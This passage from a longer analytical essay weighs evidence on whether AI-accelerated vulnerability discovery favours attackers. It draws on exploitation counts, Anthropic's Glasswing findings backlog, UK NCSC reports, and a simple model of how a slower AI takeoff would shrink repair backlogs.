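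Garrity warned that attacks often come months or years after a flaw is published, and the later figures look less reassuring. By mid-November the share of published flaws that had been exploited was still about 1.4%, but published flaws had grown so quickly that the number exploited had reached 1,363, according to Cornelißen, up from 495 in the first half of the year. If VulnCheck counted both totals in the same way, attackers went from exploiting about 80 new flaws a month to nearly 200. This growth supports Cotra's side more than Ramani and Wang's.

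Other counts show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% in a year, while published flaws rose by 105%. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's researchers found an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025. Attacks on flaws that software makers didn't yet know about rose only from 8 a month to 11. None of these counts measures how much harm the attacks did.

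Software repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public record of flaws found in open-source software. On 2 November, the record listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

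The true gap is probably smaller. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find and quietly fix flaws in their own software, and that these flaws never appear in the public record. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited only one of them. A company that can find and fix flaws in its own software has evidently sped up both steps, although its customers still have to install the updates.

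Ramani and Wang would predict slow repairs, because the step that AI speeds up least limits how much good the discoveries can do. But the delay holds back defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to repair every important flaw, while an attacker needs only one that nobody has repaired. Attackers may also find the same flaws independently. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from 2 to 1,670, and VulnCheck thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find it too.

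On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited weren't new. Cotra's side can argue that attackers did more harm without any new kind of attack, much as an attacker with a 1% chance of success gains by making more attempts. Narayanan can argue that familiar defenses still work, and the NCSC agrees that the organizations most at risk are those that neglect the basics.

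Exploitation can increase before experts notice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on early warnings. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws. Three weeks later, the agency described an increase that had begun in September.

A recent test result makes it risky to assume that attackers will go on using AI only to do old things faster. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers hadn't planted a flaw for the models to find. A real company's network differs from a test, though, so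 the models might not do as well against one.

None of this shows whether the balance has shifted towards attackers, which was Narayanan's criterion. If attacks triple but the share that succeeds falls by two thirds, the number of break-ins stays the same. Narayanan wants regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one the US defense research agency DARPA ran until 2016, in which defenses had to respond within seconds. Repeating such a contest with each new generation of models would show whether better AI helps one side more than the other.

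### What a slow takeoff would mean for the size of AI's effects

The main benefit of a slow takeoff would be time to prepare. Hinton reports that Cisco's security researchers expect the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Suppose that old code contains 10,000 flaws and developers can repair 400 a month. If AI finds 1,000 a month, the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws peaks at 6,000 after 10 months. If AI finds 500 a month, the backlog peaks at 2,000 after 20 months. Developers finish after 25 months in both cases, but halving the speed of discovery cuts the peak backlog by two thirds. If they used the extra time to hire people or automate repairs, the backlog would shrink further.

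In a slow takeoff, the tasks AI can't yet do would limit total output for longer, but AI's eventual effects could still be large. Ramani and Wang think AI may turn out to be like the steam engine, which they say "made the world an unrecognizable place". Even if output per person grew by 3% a year, it would be 19 times as large after a century.

Even in a slow takeoff, the first drastic effect might not be far off. If AI took a year to master each of the 100 fields, instead of six months, it would need a century to master them all. But if mastering any one of the five dangerous fields were enough to cause a drastic effect, we should still expect the first such effect after about 17 years.
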